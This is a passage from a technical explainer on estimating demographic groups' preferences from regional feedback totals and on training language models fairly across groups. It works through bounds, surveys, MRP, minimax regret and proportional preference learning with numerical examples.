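Finally, the developer needs predictions only for new questions and for places without files showing how each group answered, so they have to assume that the error will be similar to the error measured where such files exist. New questions seem to be harder to predict than new places. One of the models that Cao and colleagues trained scored about 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to real answers in new countries, but only 0.78 on new questions. Judgments of a language model's answers differ even more from the survey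 questions used in these tests, which were about politics, religion and social values.

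## Adding and checking with feedback from people whose group is known

Labelled feedback, meaning judgments from people whose group is recorded, can replace many of the assumptions behind these estimates. Even a small amount helps, because the accounting identity lets a developer use information about one group to learn about the others.

### What 100 labelled judgments add

Suppose each of the three regions in the running example has many thousands of people giving feedback. The developer picks 100 members of group A at random from all three, and 65 of them prefer answer 1. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or 4.8 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for A's support is about 56 to 74 percent. The regional totals still require a + 2b = 1.4, where a and b are the groups' overall support rates, so B's support must be between about 33 and 42 percent. Without the sample, the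 bounds were 20 to 100 percent for A and 20 to 60 percent for B.

The developer asked nobody in B, but B's interval is half as wide as A's because B has twice as many members. The developer would have to ask about 410 members of B to get the same precision directly. Asking 100 members of B instead of sampling A would leave A's support uncertain by about 19 points in each direction, so with two groups it is better to sample the smaller one.

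The sample also tests the earlier assumptions. If 80 percent of A preferred answer 1, as regression estimated, a random sample of 100 would contain 65 or fewer supporters only about once in 3,000 tries. The neighbourhood model's estimate of 53 percent also falls outside the interval. The sample is consistent with contextual reinforcement, which allowed anything from 53 to 80 percent.

### Combining a survey with area totals

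This calculation needs only the accounting identity and a random sample. A statistical model that also assumes constancy can extract more from the same data. Greiner and Quinn (2010), in *Exit polling and racial bloc voting*, tried this in Boston on the day of the 2008 US election. More than 400 pollsters covered 39 of the city's roughly 160 polling places and asked about 4,300 voters to fill out a questionnaire on their race and voting choices. About 57 percent responded.

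One ballot measure proposed ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of marijuana. Asian residents made up 9 percent of the city's voting-age population, too few for either precinct totals or a poll to give a precise estimate of their support. The 95 percent interval was 3 to 99 percent from the precinct totals alone and 34 to 68 percent from the poll alone. Combining the two gave 54 to 73 percent, enough to conclude that most Asian voters supported the measure.

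Greiner and Quinn suggest that the poll helped their model learn how strongly different groups' votes are correlated within a precinct. Asian voters tended to vote like their neighbours, especially white ones, and the precinct totals already provided a lot of information about white voters.

In the simulations, the combined method always beat area totals alone. Whether it beat the survey alone depended on how badly constancy failed. When constancy held, the combined intervals were up to 70 percent narrower. In a moderate failure, white support for Republicans fell from 70 percent in precincts that were 20 percent Hispanic to 55 percent in precincts that were 80 percent Hispanic. The combined method's typical error was still 35 to 60 percent lower than the survey's, although its 95 percent intervals contained the truth only about 85 percent of the time. The survey alone was clearly better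 only in a deliberately extreme case, where that support fell from 90 to 30 percent and the groups lived in the same precincts.

Sampling racially mixed precincts worked better than sampling uniform ones, because the Duncan-Davis bounds are already narrow for a group that makes up nearly all of a precinct. When the constancy assumption failed, sampling mixed precincts cut the combined method's error by 20 to 30 percent. A developer who samples some regions more heavily must reweight the answers to match where group A's members live before using them in the equation a + 2b = 1.4.

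### How a biased sample misleads

Suppose that A's true support is 65 percent, but supporters of answer 1 are 1.5 times as likely as other members to join the labelled sample. The sample will then show about 74 percent support. With 100 people, the interval runs from 65 to 82 percent, so the regression's false estimate of 80 percent would appear to pass the test. Because of the accounting identity, the sample's error also lowers the estimate for B, from 37.5 to 33 percent. With 1,000 people, the interval narrows to 71 to 76 percent, which excludes the true figure of 65 percent.

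When the developer has individual records, the usual remedy is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). The regression predicts each person's choice from traits such as age, education and region. Many combinations of traits, called cells, contain only a few people, so the model pulls the estimates for those cells towards what it would predict from similar ones. Suppose all five respondents in a cell prefer answer 1, but the model predicts 50 percent from their traits. If cells typically differ from such predictions by 10 points, the prediction counts for about as much as 25 respondents, and the estimate becomes (5 × 100 + 25 × 50) / 30, or about 58 percent. In a cell with 500 respondents, the prediction would have little effect on the estimate.

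Poststratification then weights the cells by their size in the population. If 80 of A's 100 respondents are young, and 75 percent of the young and 45 percent of the older respondents prefer answer 1, the raw figure is 69 percent. If half of A's members are older, the weighted figure is 60 percent. *Voting patterns in 2016* (2018) applied the method to polls from the 2016 US presidential election. It modelled whether each kind of person voted and for whom, then added up the cells by demographic group. A developer can model feedback and add up the cells in the same way.

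MRP can correct for a very unrepresentative sample. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled users of the Xbox games console, who were 93 percent male and 65 percent aged 18 to 29. After adjustment, their estimates agreed with those from large representative polls.

MRP fails when, among people in the same cell, willingness to respond is related to preferences. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) applied MRP to the largest academic election survey in the United States, with 26,951 confirmed voters in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024. In both years, the estimates understated the Republican share in congressional districts by 16 to 18 points on average. Among confirmed voters in 2020, a Republican voter's odds of appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times those of a Democratic voter.

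Metrick and Wang used the known 2020 results to correct the survey. They shifted and stretched its district estimates on the log-odds scale until the error no longer depended on how Republican a district was, then applied the same correction to 2024. The corrected 95 percent ranges contained the actual result in 98.2 percent of districts.

Regional choice shares can serve the same purpose as the election results. Suppose the developer samples both groups, and supporters of answer 1 are again 1.5 times as likely to take part. The samples show 74 percent support for answer 1 in A and 47 percent in B, which would imply 56 percent overall. The regional totals give 46.7 percent, so the sample must be biased. Dividing the odds of support in each group by 1.5 restores the total and gives the true rates of 65 percent in A and 37.5 percent in B.

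This works only if the bias is equally strong in both groups, because one total can't determine two separate corrections. Metrick and Wang also tried two versions that applied the correction within demographic cells, and neither improved on the simpler one. They compared their estimates with district results, so their success doesn't show that the correction makes estimates for demographic groups accurate.

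Weighting can also improve the training data directly. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that models for detecting offensive language did worse when their training judgments came from an unrepresentative pool of people. Repeating some of the existing judgments so that the pool better matched the population made the models' probabilities more accurate. The paper advises weighting by traits that affect both who takes part and how they judge. This requires datasets that record those traits, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges the builders of preference datasets to record them.

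### Repeated questions and an option to abstain

Even a perfect estimate of A's support leaves its meaning open. A figure of 65 percent could arise in at least three ways:

- Every member chooses answer 1 with a probability of 65 percent.
- 65 percent of members always choose answer 1, and the rest always choose answer 2.
- 30 percent firmly prefer answer 1, and the other 70 percent have no preference but pick at random when forced to choose.

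*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases, however many the developer collects. The developer can separate them by asking the same person twice, as described earlier, or by letting people abstain.

| | Two members disagree | One member gives two different answers | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
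| Firm split | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly no preference | 45.5% | 35% | 70% |

The gap between the first two columns measures lasting disagreement. If choices count as +1 and −1, the variance of people's average choices is twice this gap, or 0 in the first case, 0.91 in the second and 0.21 in the third. Repeated questions alone would not reveal the third case, since a group of moderately unsure people could also contradict themselves 35 percent of the time. Only the abstentions show that most members do not mind which answer they get. A developer should average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and perhaps ask a better question in the third.

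The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their underlying preference. If people remember and repeat their first answer, disagreement will look more lasting than it is. Abstention also requires fewer samples. In Saravanan and colleagues' analysis, the sample sizes that guarantee the right response include 16 times as many repeated pairs as judgments with an abstain option. In their simulations, which they built to match the theory, combining the two kinds of feedback was the only reliable way to pick the right response.

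Both kinds of information could come from regional totals. The percentage of people in a region who abstain, or who give the same answer twice, is also an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the region. The developer could therefore apply the same bounds and regressions to these percentages.

### Rankings of three or more answers

Asking people to rank three or more answers, or to pick the best of them, can reveal hidden types that choices between two answers do not, such as the two exactly opposed types that Chidambaram and colleagues studied.

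Pooled pairwise comparisons can sometimes identify conflicting groups. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that if a population consists of exactly two types, and each follows the Bradley-Terry formula, pairwise choices determine both types except in rare special cases. One such case is two equally common, exactly opposed types. The result relies on knowing that there are two types and that the formula is exact. Identifying the types in a population close to a special case would presumably require very large samples.

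A type is still not a demographic group. If 40 percent of the people in region 3 belong to one type, they could be all of B's members there or two thirds of A's. The type's share of each region is another regional total, so dividing it between the groups is the same problem as the original one.

In an experiment with GlobalOpinionQA, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. They sorted these people into types without using their countries and trained a model for each type. The best model for each country was at worst 2.5 points less accurate than models trained with the true country labels. But to find out which model was best for a country, the researchers had to test the models on answers they knew came from that country. A developer could do this with a modest labelled sample, by asking people which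 group they belong to and enough other questions to place them in a type.

### Whom to ask first

Labelled feedback costs money, so a developer has to decide whose judgments to buy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes welfare-aware preference acquisition. The method starts with a language model's predictions of how each person would compare pairs of answers, then replaces some of them with real judgments.

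For each possible question, the method first estimates how wrong the prediction is. If the model gives answer 1 a probability of p and three other language models give it an average probability of q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

When the model predicts 90 percent and the others also average 90 percent, this is 0.09. When the others average 40 percent, it is 0.49, and asking the person is worth much more.

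The method then multiplies this gain by two weights. The first is a fixed weight for members of a group the developer has chosen to favour. The second is larger for people whom the current predictions represent badly. In the main setting, the first weight doubles the gain for members of the favoured group. The second makes the same gain count about 1.6 times as much for someone with an accuracy score of 75 as for someone with a score of 85.

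The researchers tested this on simulated people from several regions, with a budget of 20 percent of all comparisons. The table gives accuracy scores for the African set, where 100 means the training labels match people's preferences perfectly.

| | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real judgments | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random choice of questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
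| Welfare-aware, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare-aware, both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring one group did little harm to the others here, but only because the second priority limited how much that group was favoured. With the double weight alone, over a third of the budget went to the favoured tenth of people, and accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-served.

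Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. With both priorities, the models achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that real judgments on every comparison would have brought. The strongest competing method achieved 50 to 59 percent, though the absolute difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The priorities mattered much less after training. In the two regions where the researchers varied them, scores for people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing informative questions helped, but there is little evidence that favouring a group when buying labels produces a model that serves it better.

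The favoured group was a random tenth of the simulated people, so the tests don't show what happens with a real demographic group whose members share opinions. The method also doesn't use regional totals. A developer who has them could prioritise groups with wide bounds, which in the running example means A.

Questions chosen this way are unsuitable for estimating support rates. The method picks comparisons where the model is probably wrong, so the people who answer any one question are not a random sample of their group. The developer should set aside part of the budget for a random sample and keep it out of training.

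### Checks before using the estimates

That random sample provides the most direct check. The developer estimates group support from the regional totals on many questions, then compares the estimates with labelled answers that weren't used to produce them. Part of any difference is sampling error. If each group's sample has 100 people and the estimates typically differ from the sample's figures by 10 points, sampling error is about 5 points, and the real error of the estimates is about √(10² − 5²), or 8.7 points.

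As with simulated groups, a model can have a low average error and still erase differences between groups. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, point out that a fairness test comparing error rates can also miss this problem. If two groups hold opposite views and a model predicts 50 percent support in both, it passes the test because its errors are equally large for each group.

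They propose a measure called consensus distortion, which takes the largest error in any group's predicted support for each proposal and averages these errors over all proposals. In the running example, if the sample's 65 percent for A and the implied 37.5 percent for B are correct, regression is off by 15 points for A and 7.5 for B, so its distortion is 15. The neighbourhood model's distortion is 12. On those figures, the gap between the groups is 27.5 points, which regression overstates at 50 and the neighbourhood model understates at 9.5.

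Two further measures concern predictions for individuals. Worst-group accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supporters and its accuracy on opponents, taken for the group where that average is lowest. The equalized odds ratio compares how often the model correctly predicts support in each group, and how often it wrongly predicts support. A ratio of 1 means both rates are the same for every group.

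Lequeu and colleagues applied these measures to online consultations, where participants vote on a few proposals and a model predicts their missing votes. The most accurate model overall ranked sixth on consensus distortion. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained about 13 percent of the variation in distortion between political groups. The lowest average distortion of any model was 21.7 points. Some of that distortion may be due to chance, since two of the three consultations with demographic data had only about six votes per proposal, but accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a model's predictions preserved group differences.

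The ICML position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends that researchers disclose four things when they publish work on pluralistic alignment. For the running example, the disclosures could be as follows.

| Disclosure | Running example |
|---|---|
| Composition of the groups | A makes up 10, 30 and 60 percent of the feedback-givers in the three regions |
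| Results within each group | 56 to 74 percent support in A, 33 to 42 percent in B |
| Identification gap | 20 to 100 percent in A and 20 to 60 percent in B from regional totals alone |
| Sensitivity to the assumed mixture | B's estimate is 39 percent if A is 30 percent of all feedback-givers, and 34 percent if A is 40 percent |

The second and third rows show different kinds of uncertainty. More labelled judgments would narrow the ranges in the second row, but more regional feedback of the same kind would not change those in the third. The last row is reassuring in this case because the developer measured A's support directly, so a mistake about composition affects only the estimate for B. With regression, such a mistake can affect the estimates for both groups, as the earlier example of unequal participation showed.

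## Training one model when group estimates are uncertain

After these checks, a developer may have a support rate for each group, a range for each, or only the regional totals. The training method determines which of these is enough. Many methods for serving people who disagree need feedback or rewards from every group, but a few need only the overall percentage of people who prefer each answer to each alternative.

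### Methods that need feedback from each group

An early method trains the model to help whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons must fall short for some groups. The minimum shortfall grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. They instead give each group its own reward model. In each round of training, the developer calculates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the lowest.

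Developers rarely have rewards for each group, so the method can also look for groups in individuals' choices. It assigns each person to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits the models, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups with opposed tastes, it sorted everyone correctly within four rounds.

The same paper shows that a reward model trained on pooled feedback can predict a minority's choices poorly. With equal numbers from two simulated groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. The new method helped less when the groups were equal in size. Judged by each group's tastes, answers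 from a model trained with it beat the original model's in 57.5 and 60 percent of comparisons, compared with 56 and 52 percent for a model trained on a single reward.

Regional totals don't record which choices came from the same person, so a developer can't sort them this way. The developer could instead use reward models fitted to estimated group support, but would then have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale. Adding 5 points to every reward for group B leaves B's predicted choices unchanged, but it could make group A look worst off in every round.

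*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring every group from 0 to 1. It uses federated learning, so each group's data stay with the group. The language model predicts what percentage of people would choose each option in a survey question. Each group compares this with a small model's prediction of its own members' answers and returns a score for how close the two are. A central server combines the scores into one reward.

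A simple average of the scores can hide a badly served group, while using only the lowest score ignores everyone else. APPA gives every group a weight that depends on its past scores. If h is a group's running average, its weight is proportional to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1).

For two groups with averages of 0.6 and 0.8, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When all scores are nearly equal, the method switches to a simple average.

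The researchers tested APPA on GlobalOpinionQA, with countries as groups, and on an American survey dataset, with groups defined by traits such as religion, income and party. APPA raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent compared with averaging. On the country data, it improved the worst-served country's score more than training on the lowest score alone did. The smallest language model was an exception on the American data, where its average score was lower under APPA (0.780) than when it trained on the lowest score alone (0.823). All these scores measure agreement with the small models' predictions rather than the survey answers, so any error in those predictions affects both training and testing.

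### When a region stands in for a group

A developer could run APPA directly on regional feedback, because each region can supply a set of answer percentages just as a demographic group can. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) already treated each country as one group. With an earlier version of the adaptive weights and the best-performing rewards, its fairness index reached about 0.99, where 1 means every country has the same score. But a model can serve all countries equally well and still serve one demographic group badly in each of them.

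Suppose group A makes up 10, 20 and 30 percent of three equally large regions, and group B makes up the rest. In every region, 80 percent of A and 30 percent of B prefer answer 1. Then 35, 40 and 45 percent of people in the three regions prefer answer 1, so most people in each region prefer answer 2. To protect the worst-off region, the model should always give answer 2. At least 55 percent of people in each region then get the answer they prefer, but only 20 percent of A's members do, compared with 70 percent of B's. To protect the worst-off demographic group, the model should give each answer half the time, so that members of both groups get the answer they prefer half the time.

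The same thing happens if the model has to match answer percentages, as in APPA. The best compromise between the regions is to give answer 1 in 40 percent of cases, which is within 5 points of every region's choice share. But 40 percent is 10 points from group B's support rate and 40 points from group A's. A compromise between the two groups would be 55 percent, 25 points from each.

Protecting regions helps a group less when the group is spread more evenly across them. In the running example, where A makes up 60 percent of region 3, both aims would lead to an even mix of answers if A's support were 80 percent and B's were 30 percent.

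### Training on pooled choices

Some methods use only pooled choices, which a developer can calculate by adding up the regional totals. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the model always gives that answer. Sometimes no answer does, because most people prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, and the model then gives each of the three some of the time.

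This method offers a guarantee about average utility, meaning how much people value the answers they get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2. Halpern and colleagues note that no method can do better with one comparison per person. For standard RLHF, distortion is at least about η even without a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

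A guarantee about the average does not protect any particular group. If 51 percent of people prefer answer 1 and 49 percent prefer answer 2, both RLHF (without the drift penalty) and Nash learning always give answer 1. A shift of two percentage points would make both always give answer 2.

### Proportional training without group labels

*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model give each answer roughly as often as the share of people who like it best. The paper assumes that each person can rank all the answers, and it groups people by their favourite. The method must estimate the groups' sizes from pairwise choices, without group labels.

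They ask that any such method satisfy four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If an answer moves up in someone's ranking, the model never gives it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred answer at least as often.
- **Population-proportional representation.** The model gives each group's favourite at least α times as often as the group's share of the population. The number α can depend on the population but must be above zero, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.
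- **Population-bounded robustness.** A group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size.

Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer would satisfy all four axioms, with α = 1. But pairwise choices do not always reveal how many people have each favourite. The proof uses two populations:

| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
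|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | One third | Two thirds |
| 2, 1, 3 | One third | None |
| 3, 1, 2 | One third | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | None | One third |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. A method that uses only these percentages must therefore train the same model for both populations. But exact proportionality would require the model to give the three answers equally often in population 1 and never give answer 2 in population 2, so no such method can achieve it in both, however many comparisons it collects.

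The choices do limit the size of each group. Everyone whose favourite is answer 1 will choose it over any rival, so their share of the population can't exceed answer 1's share in its weakest contest. Call this upper limit u. Kim and colleagues give each answer with probability

u / (sum of all the u values).

In both populations, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3. The model therefore gives the three answers with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent. In population 1, the groups that favour answers 2 and 3 get 25 percent instead of 33. In population 2, the group that favours answer 1 gets 50 percent instead of 67, and the group that favours answer 3 gets 25 instead of 33. Every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. In general, the guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate before training. With only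 two answers, the limits are the choice shares themselves and add up to 1, so every group gets exactly its proportional share.

The method also limits the gain from misreporting. A group with share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w) / 2, which is 60 percent when w is one fifth.

No method can guarantee proportionality and also always give an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. If 60 percent of people prefer answer 1, majority rule gives it every time, and the other 40 percent never get their favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore let developers choose a compromise by setting t in a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to u × e^(tu). At t = 0 the model is as proportional as the method allows, and as t grows it approaches majority rule. In the running example, the model gives answer 1 in 46.7 percent of cases at t =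 0, which matches the overall choice share, and in 31 percent at t = 10.

One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons, but some groups' favourites were never recommended. At its most proportional setting, the new method won only 60 percent of these comparisons, while the worst-represented group got 49 percent of its proportional share on average. The upper limits on the groups' population shares averaged 18.9 percent, so the theory guaranteed each group about 26 percent of its proportional share.

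The results for language models were much weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on choices from pairs of simulated groups. In one pair, one group wanted answers suited to a young child and the other wanted answers suited to a PhD student. The table compares the most proportional setting with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Representation is the fraction of its proportional share that a group received, taking the lower of the two groups' values. The win rate is against the original model.

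| How the groups differ | Representation, new method | Representation, DPO | Win rate, new method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.54 | 0.52 | 76% | 77% |
| Amount of information | 0.14 | 0.14 | 83% | 82% |
| Style | 0.75 | 0.80 | 84% | 83% |

The new method was no more proportional than DPO overall, and training with it took more compute. Another language model sorted the answers by group, so some of the differences may be measurement error. So far, the support for the method comes from the theory and the film experiment.

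The method's main advantage for a developer with regional feedback is that it can use the totals as they are. But it groups people by their favourite answer, not by age or religion. If everyone in a small religious group has the same favourite, the method protects that answer at least in proportion to the group's size. If members disagree, it protects each favourite according to its support in the whole population, and it cannot show how well the group fares overall.

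Proportionality can also apply across many prompts instead of within each one. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies sequences of decisions in which each group should have influence in proportion to its size. A group with a third of the people might get its way on about a third of the prompts. This would suit tasks where the developer must choose one answer per prompt, but the method requires each person's rankings, which regional totals do not contain.

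### How the objectives respond to uncertainty

The objectives differ in how much they depend on the estimates for demographic groups. In the running example, A makes up a third of the people. Suppose 80 percent of A and 30 percent of B prefer answer 1. One model answers everyone, and the developer counts how many people get the answer they prefer.

| Objective | How often to give answer 1 | Satisfied in A | Satisfied in B |
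|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, counting people equally | Never | 20% | 70% |
| Highest average, counting groups equally | Always | 80% | 30% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional to overall support | 46.7% | 48% | 51% |

Two of these, the average over people and the proportional objective, need no group estimates because they depend only on the overall choice share of 46.7 percent, which the developer knows. Both therefore give the same result for every pair of group support rates within the bounds.

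Counting groups equally makes the choice of answer much more sensitive to the estimate of A's support. Because a + 2b = 1.4, the average of the two groups' support rates is 0.35 + a/4, which exceeds 50 percent when A's support exceeds 60 percent. The regression estimate of 80 percent therefore favours always giving answer 1, while the neighbourhood model's 53 percent favours always giving answer 2. Even the sample of 100 members of A doesn't settle the choice, because its confidence interval of 56 to 74 percent includes 60 percent.

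With two answers, the worst-group objective usually leads to the same even mix even when the group estimates change. If most of one group prefers answer 1 and most of the other prefers answer 2, any move away from 50 percent hurts one of them. In the running example, the groups are split this way whenever A's support is above 50 percent or below 40. An even mix satisfies half of each group whatever its members want, so a developer could guarantee this without collecting any feedback.

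The case for the worst-group objective is that an average can overlook a small group entirely. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves this for a population in two parts, where a model that neglects the smaller part scores higher on average, while one that protects it scores higher on the worst-case objective. It also shows that a steerable model can reduce the conflict. If the model comes close to the best possible result for every preference it is told to follow, it also comes close to the best worst-case result.

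All of this counts how many people get their preferred answer, but a developer may also care how strongly they prefer it. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an objective that favors equality ranks the first answer higher. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't use such an objective because a divided population can't be distinguished from an indifferent one. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions.

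### Minimising the largest possible loss

When the model's input identifies the user's group, the developer can use the bounds on that group's support directly. One approach is minimax regret, which *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Regret here is the highest percentage of members who could have received the answer they prefer, had the developer known the group's true support, minus the percentage who actually receive it. The developer chooses the mix of answers whose largest possible regret is smallest.

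The regional totals alone place A's support for answer 1 between 20 and 100 percent. Let q be the probability that the model gives answer 1 to a member of A.

- If all of A prefers answer 1, always giving it would satisfy everyone. The mix satisfies only a fraction q, so the regret is 1 − q.
- If 20 percent of A prefers it, answer 2 would satisfy 80 percent. Each use of answer 1 satisfies 60 points fewer, so the regret is 0.6q.

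Raising q reduces one regret and increases the other, so the best choice makes them equal. Solving 1 − q = 0.6q gives q = 0.625, where the largest possible regret is 0.375, or 37.5 points.

For B, the bounds are 20 and 60 percent. If 60 percent of B prefers answer 1, each use of answer 2 loses 20 points, and if 20 percent does, each use of answer 1 loses 60. Solving 0.2(1 − q) = 0.6q gives q = 0.25 and a largest regret of 15 points. For any lower bound L below one half and upper bound U above it, the formula is

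q = (2U − 1) / (2(U − L)).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on support for answer 1 | 20–100% | 20–60% |
| Best probability of giving answer 1 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Largest possible regret | 37.5 points | 15 points |
| Largest regret if the model must always give one answer | 60 points | 20 points |

Group A faces the larger possible loss because its bounds are wider, even though the developer treats both groups by the same rule.

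If the model must always give the same answer within a group, *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows that the minimax-regret choice depends on the midpoint of the bounds. The midpoints are 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B, so the model would give A answer 1 and B answer 2. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that mixing answers helps only when the bounds don't determine which option is better. If the developer accepts contextual reinforcement, which puts A's support between 53 and 80 percent and B's between 30 and 43.5 percent, the model should always give A answer 1 and B answer 2. The largest regret is then zero, even though neither support rate is known exactly.

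A more cautious developer might instead maximise the smallest percentage of members who could be satisfied. This again gives an even mix for both groups, because their bounds include 50 percent. Minimax regret makes more use of the bounds but takes more risk. With q = 0.625, between 42.5 and 62.5 percent of A's members get their preferred answer, depending on A's true preferences.

The result changes if the model doesn't know whom it is answering. To minimise the larger of the two groups' possible regrets, it must then give answer 1 to everyone 62.5 percent of the time. A's largest regret stays at 37.5 points, but B's rises from 15 to 37.5. The lack of information about A makes the answers riskier for B too, so a labelled sample of A's members could help both groups.

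### When people would accept several answers

Counting only people's preferred answers can overstate these losses, because many people may accept more than one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions about local life. Each question came with three answers, which three participants marked as acceptable or not. For example, "1957" and "1963" could both be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

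For 85 of the 107 questions (79 percent), at least two answers each had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three judges accepted them. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the others, even though most judges accepted them too. Answers in position A won 57 questions and those in position C won only 14, but they had majority support in 79 and 73 questions respectively, so counting only winners greatly exaggerated A's lead. Ties may explain part of the exaggeration, because 44 questions had no single winner until the researchers broke the tie, and the result depended on how they did so.

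Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they judged. If each judgment had independently had a 65 percent chance of being favourable, about 80 percent of the questions would have had at least two answers with majority support, close to the 79 percent observed. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but not that they shared particular cultural views. The evidence for shared views comes from participants' written reasons, such as approval of an answer that explained a proverb as a gentle invitation. By a stricter standard, 21.5 percent of the questions had at least two answers that all three judges accepted. Chua and colleagues present the study as a test of whether the problem can occur, not as an estimate for Malaysia.

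A developer can also collect the percentage of people in each region who accept each answer, and apply the same bounds. For example, if at least 80 percent of both A and B would accept answer 2, a model that always gives answer 2 would give an unacceptable answer to at most 20 percent of either group, even if most of A prefers answer 1.

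## Deciding which groups count

The methods described so far start from a list of groups that someone has already chosen. The regional totals don't show which groups belong on the list, but the choice affects how the trained model behaves.

### Training on different groups' feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers all came from the same set, so differences in topic can't explain differences between groups.

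Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the rating scale.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results.

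| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −3.5 points |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points |

All three differences were statistically significant, but some technical choices had larger effects. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority rating for each answer cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

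Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, so the experiment shows that different people's feedback produces different models, but not that any group was better served by a model trained on its own feedback. Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they may apply a different standard from the one GPT-4o-mini used.

Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other, so a model trained on women's feedback, for example, follows an average of differing views. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44.

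### Grounds for counting a group

Ali and colleagues left age out of their training experiment because it had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. In effect, they counted a group if its preferences were distinct. This test is sensible because if two groups want the same answers, a model that serves one also serves the other. But it requires estimates of the groups' preferences before anyone has decided which groups to study, and estimates from regional data tend to exaggerate differences. The test would also exclude a group that has long been ignored but agrees with the majority on the questions tested.

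A simpler principle is to count every person equally. Groups then matter mainly for finding out who is missing from the feedback. In the earlier example of unequal participation, B's members responded twice as often as A's. To count residents equally, the developer would have to give each response from A twice the weight of one from B, which requires knowing how often each group responds.

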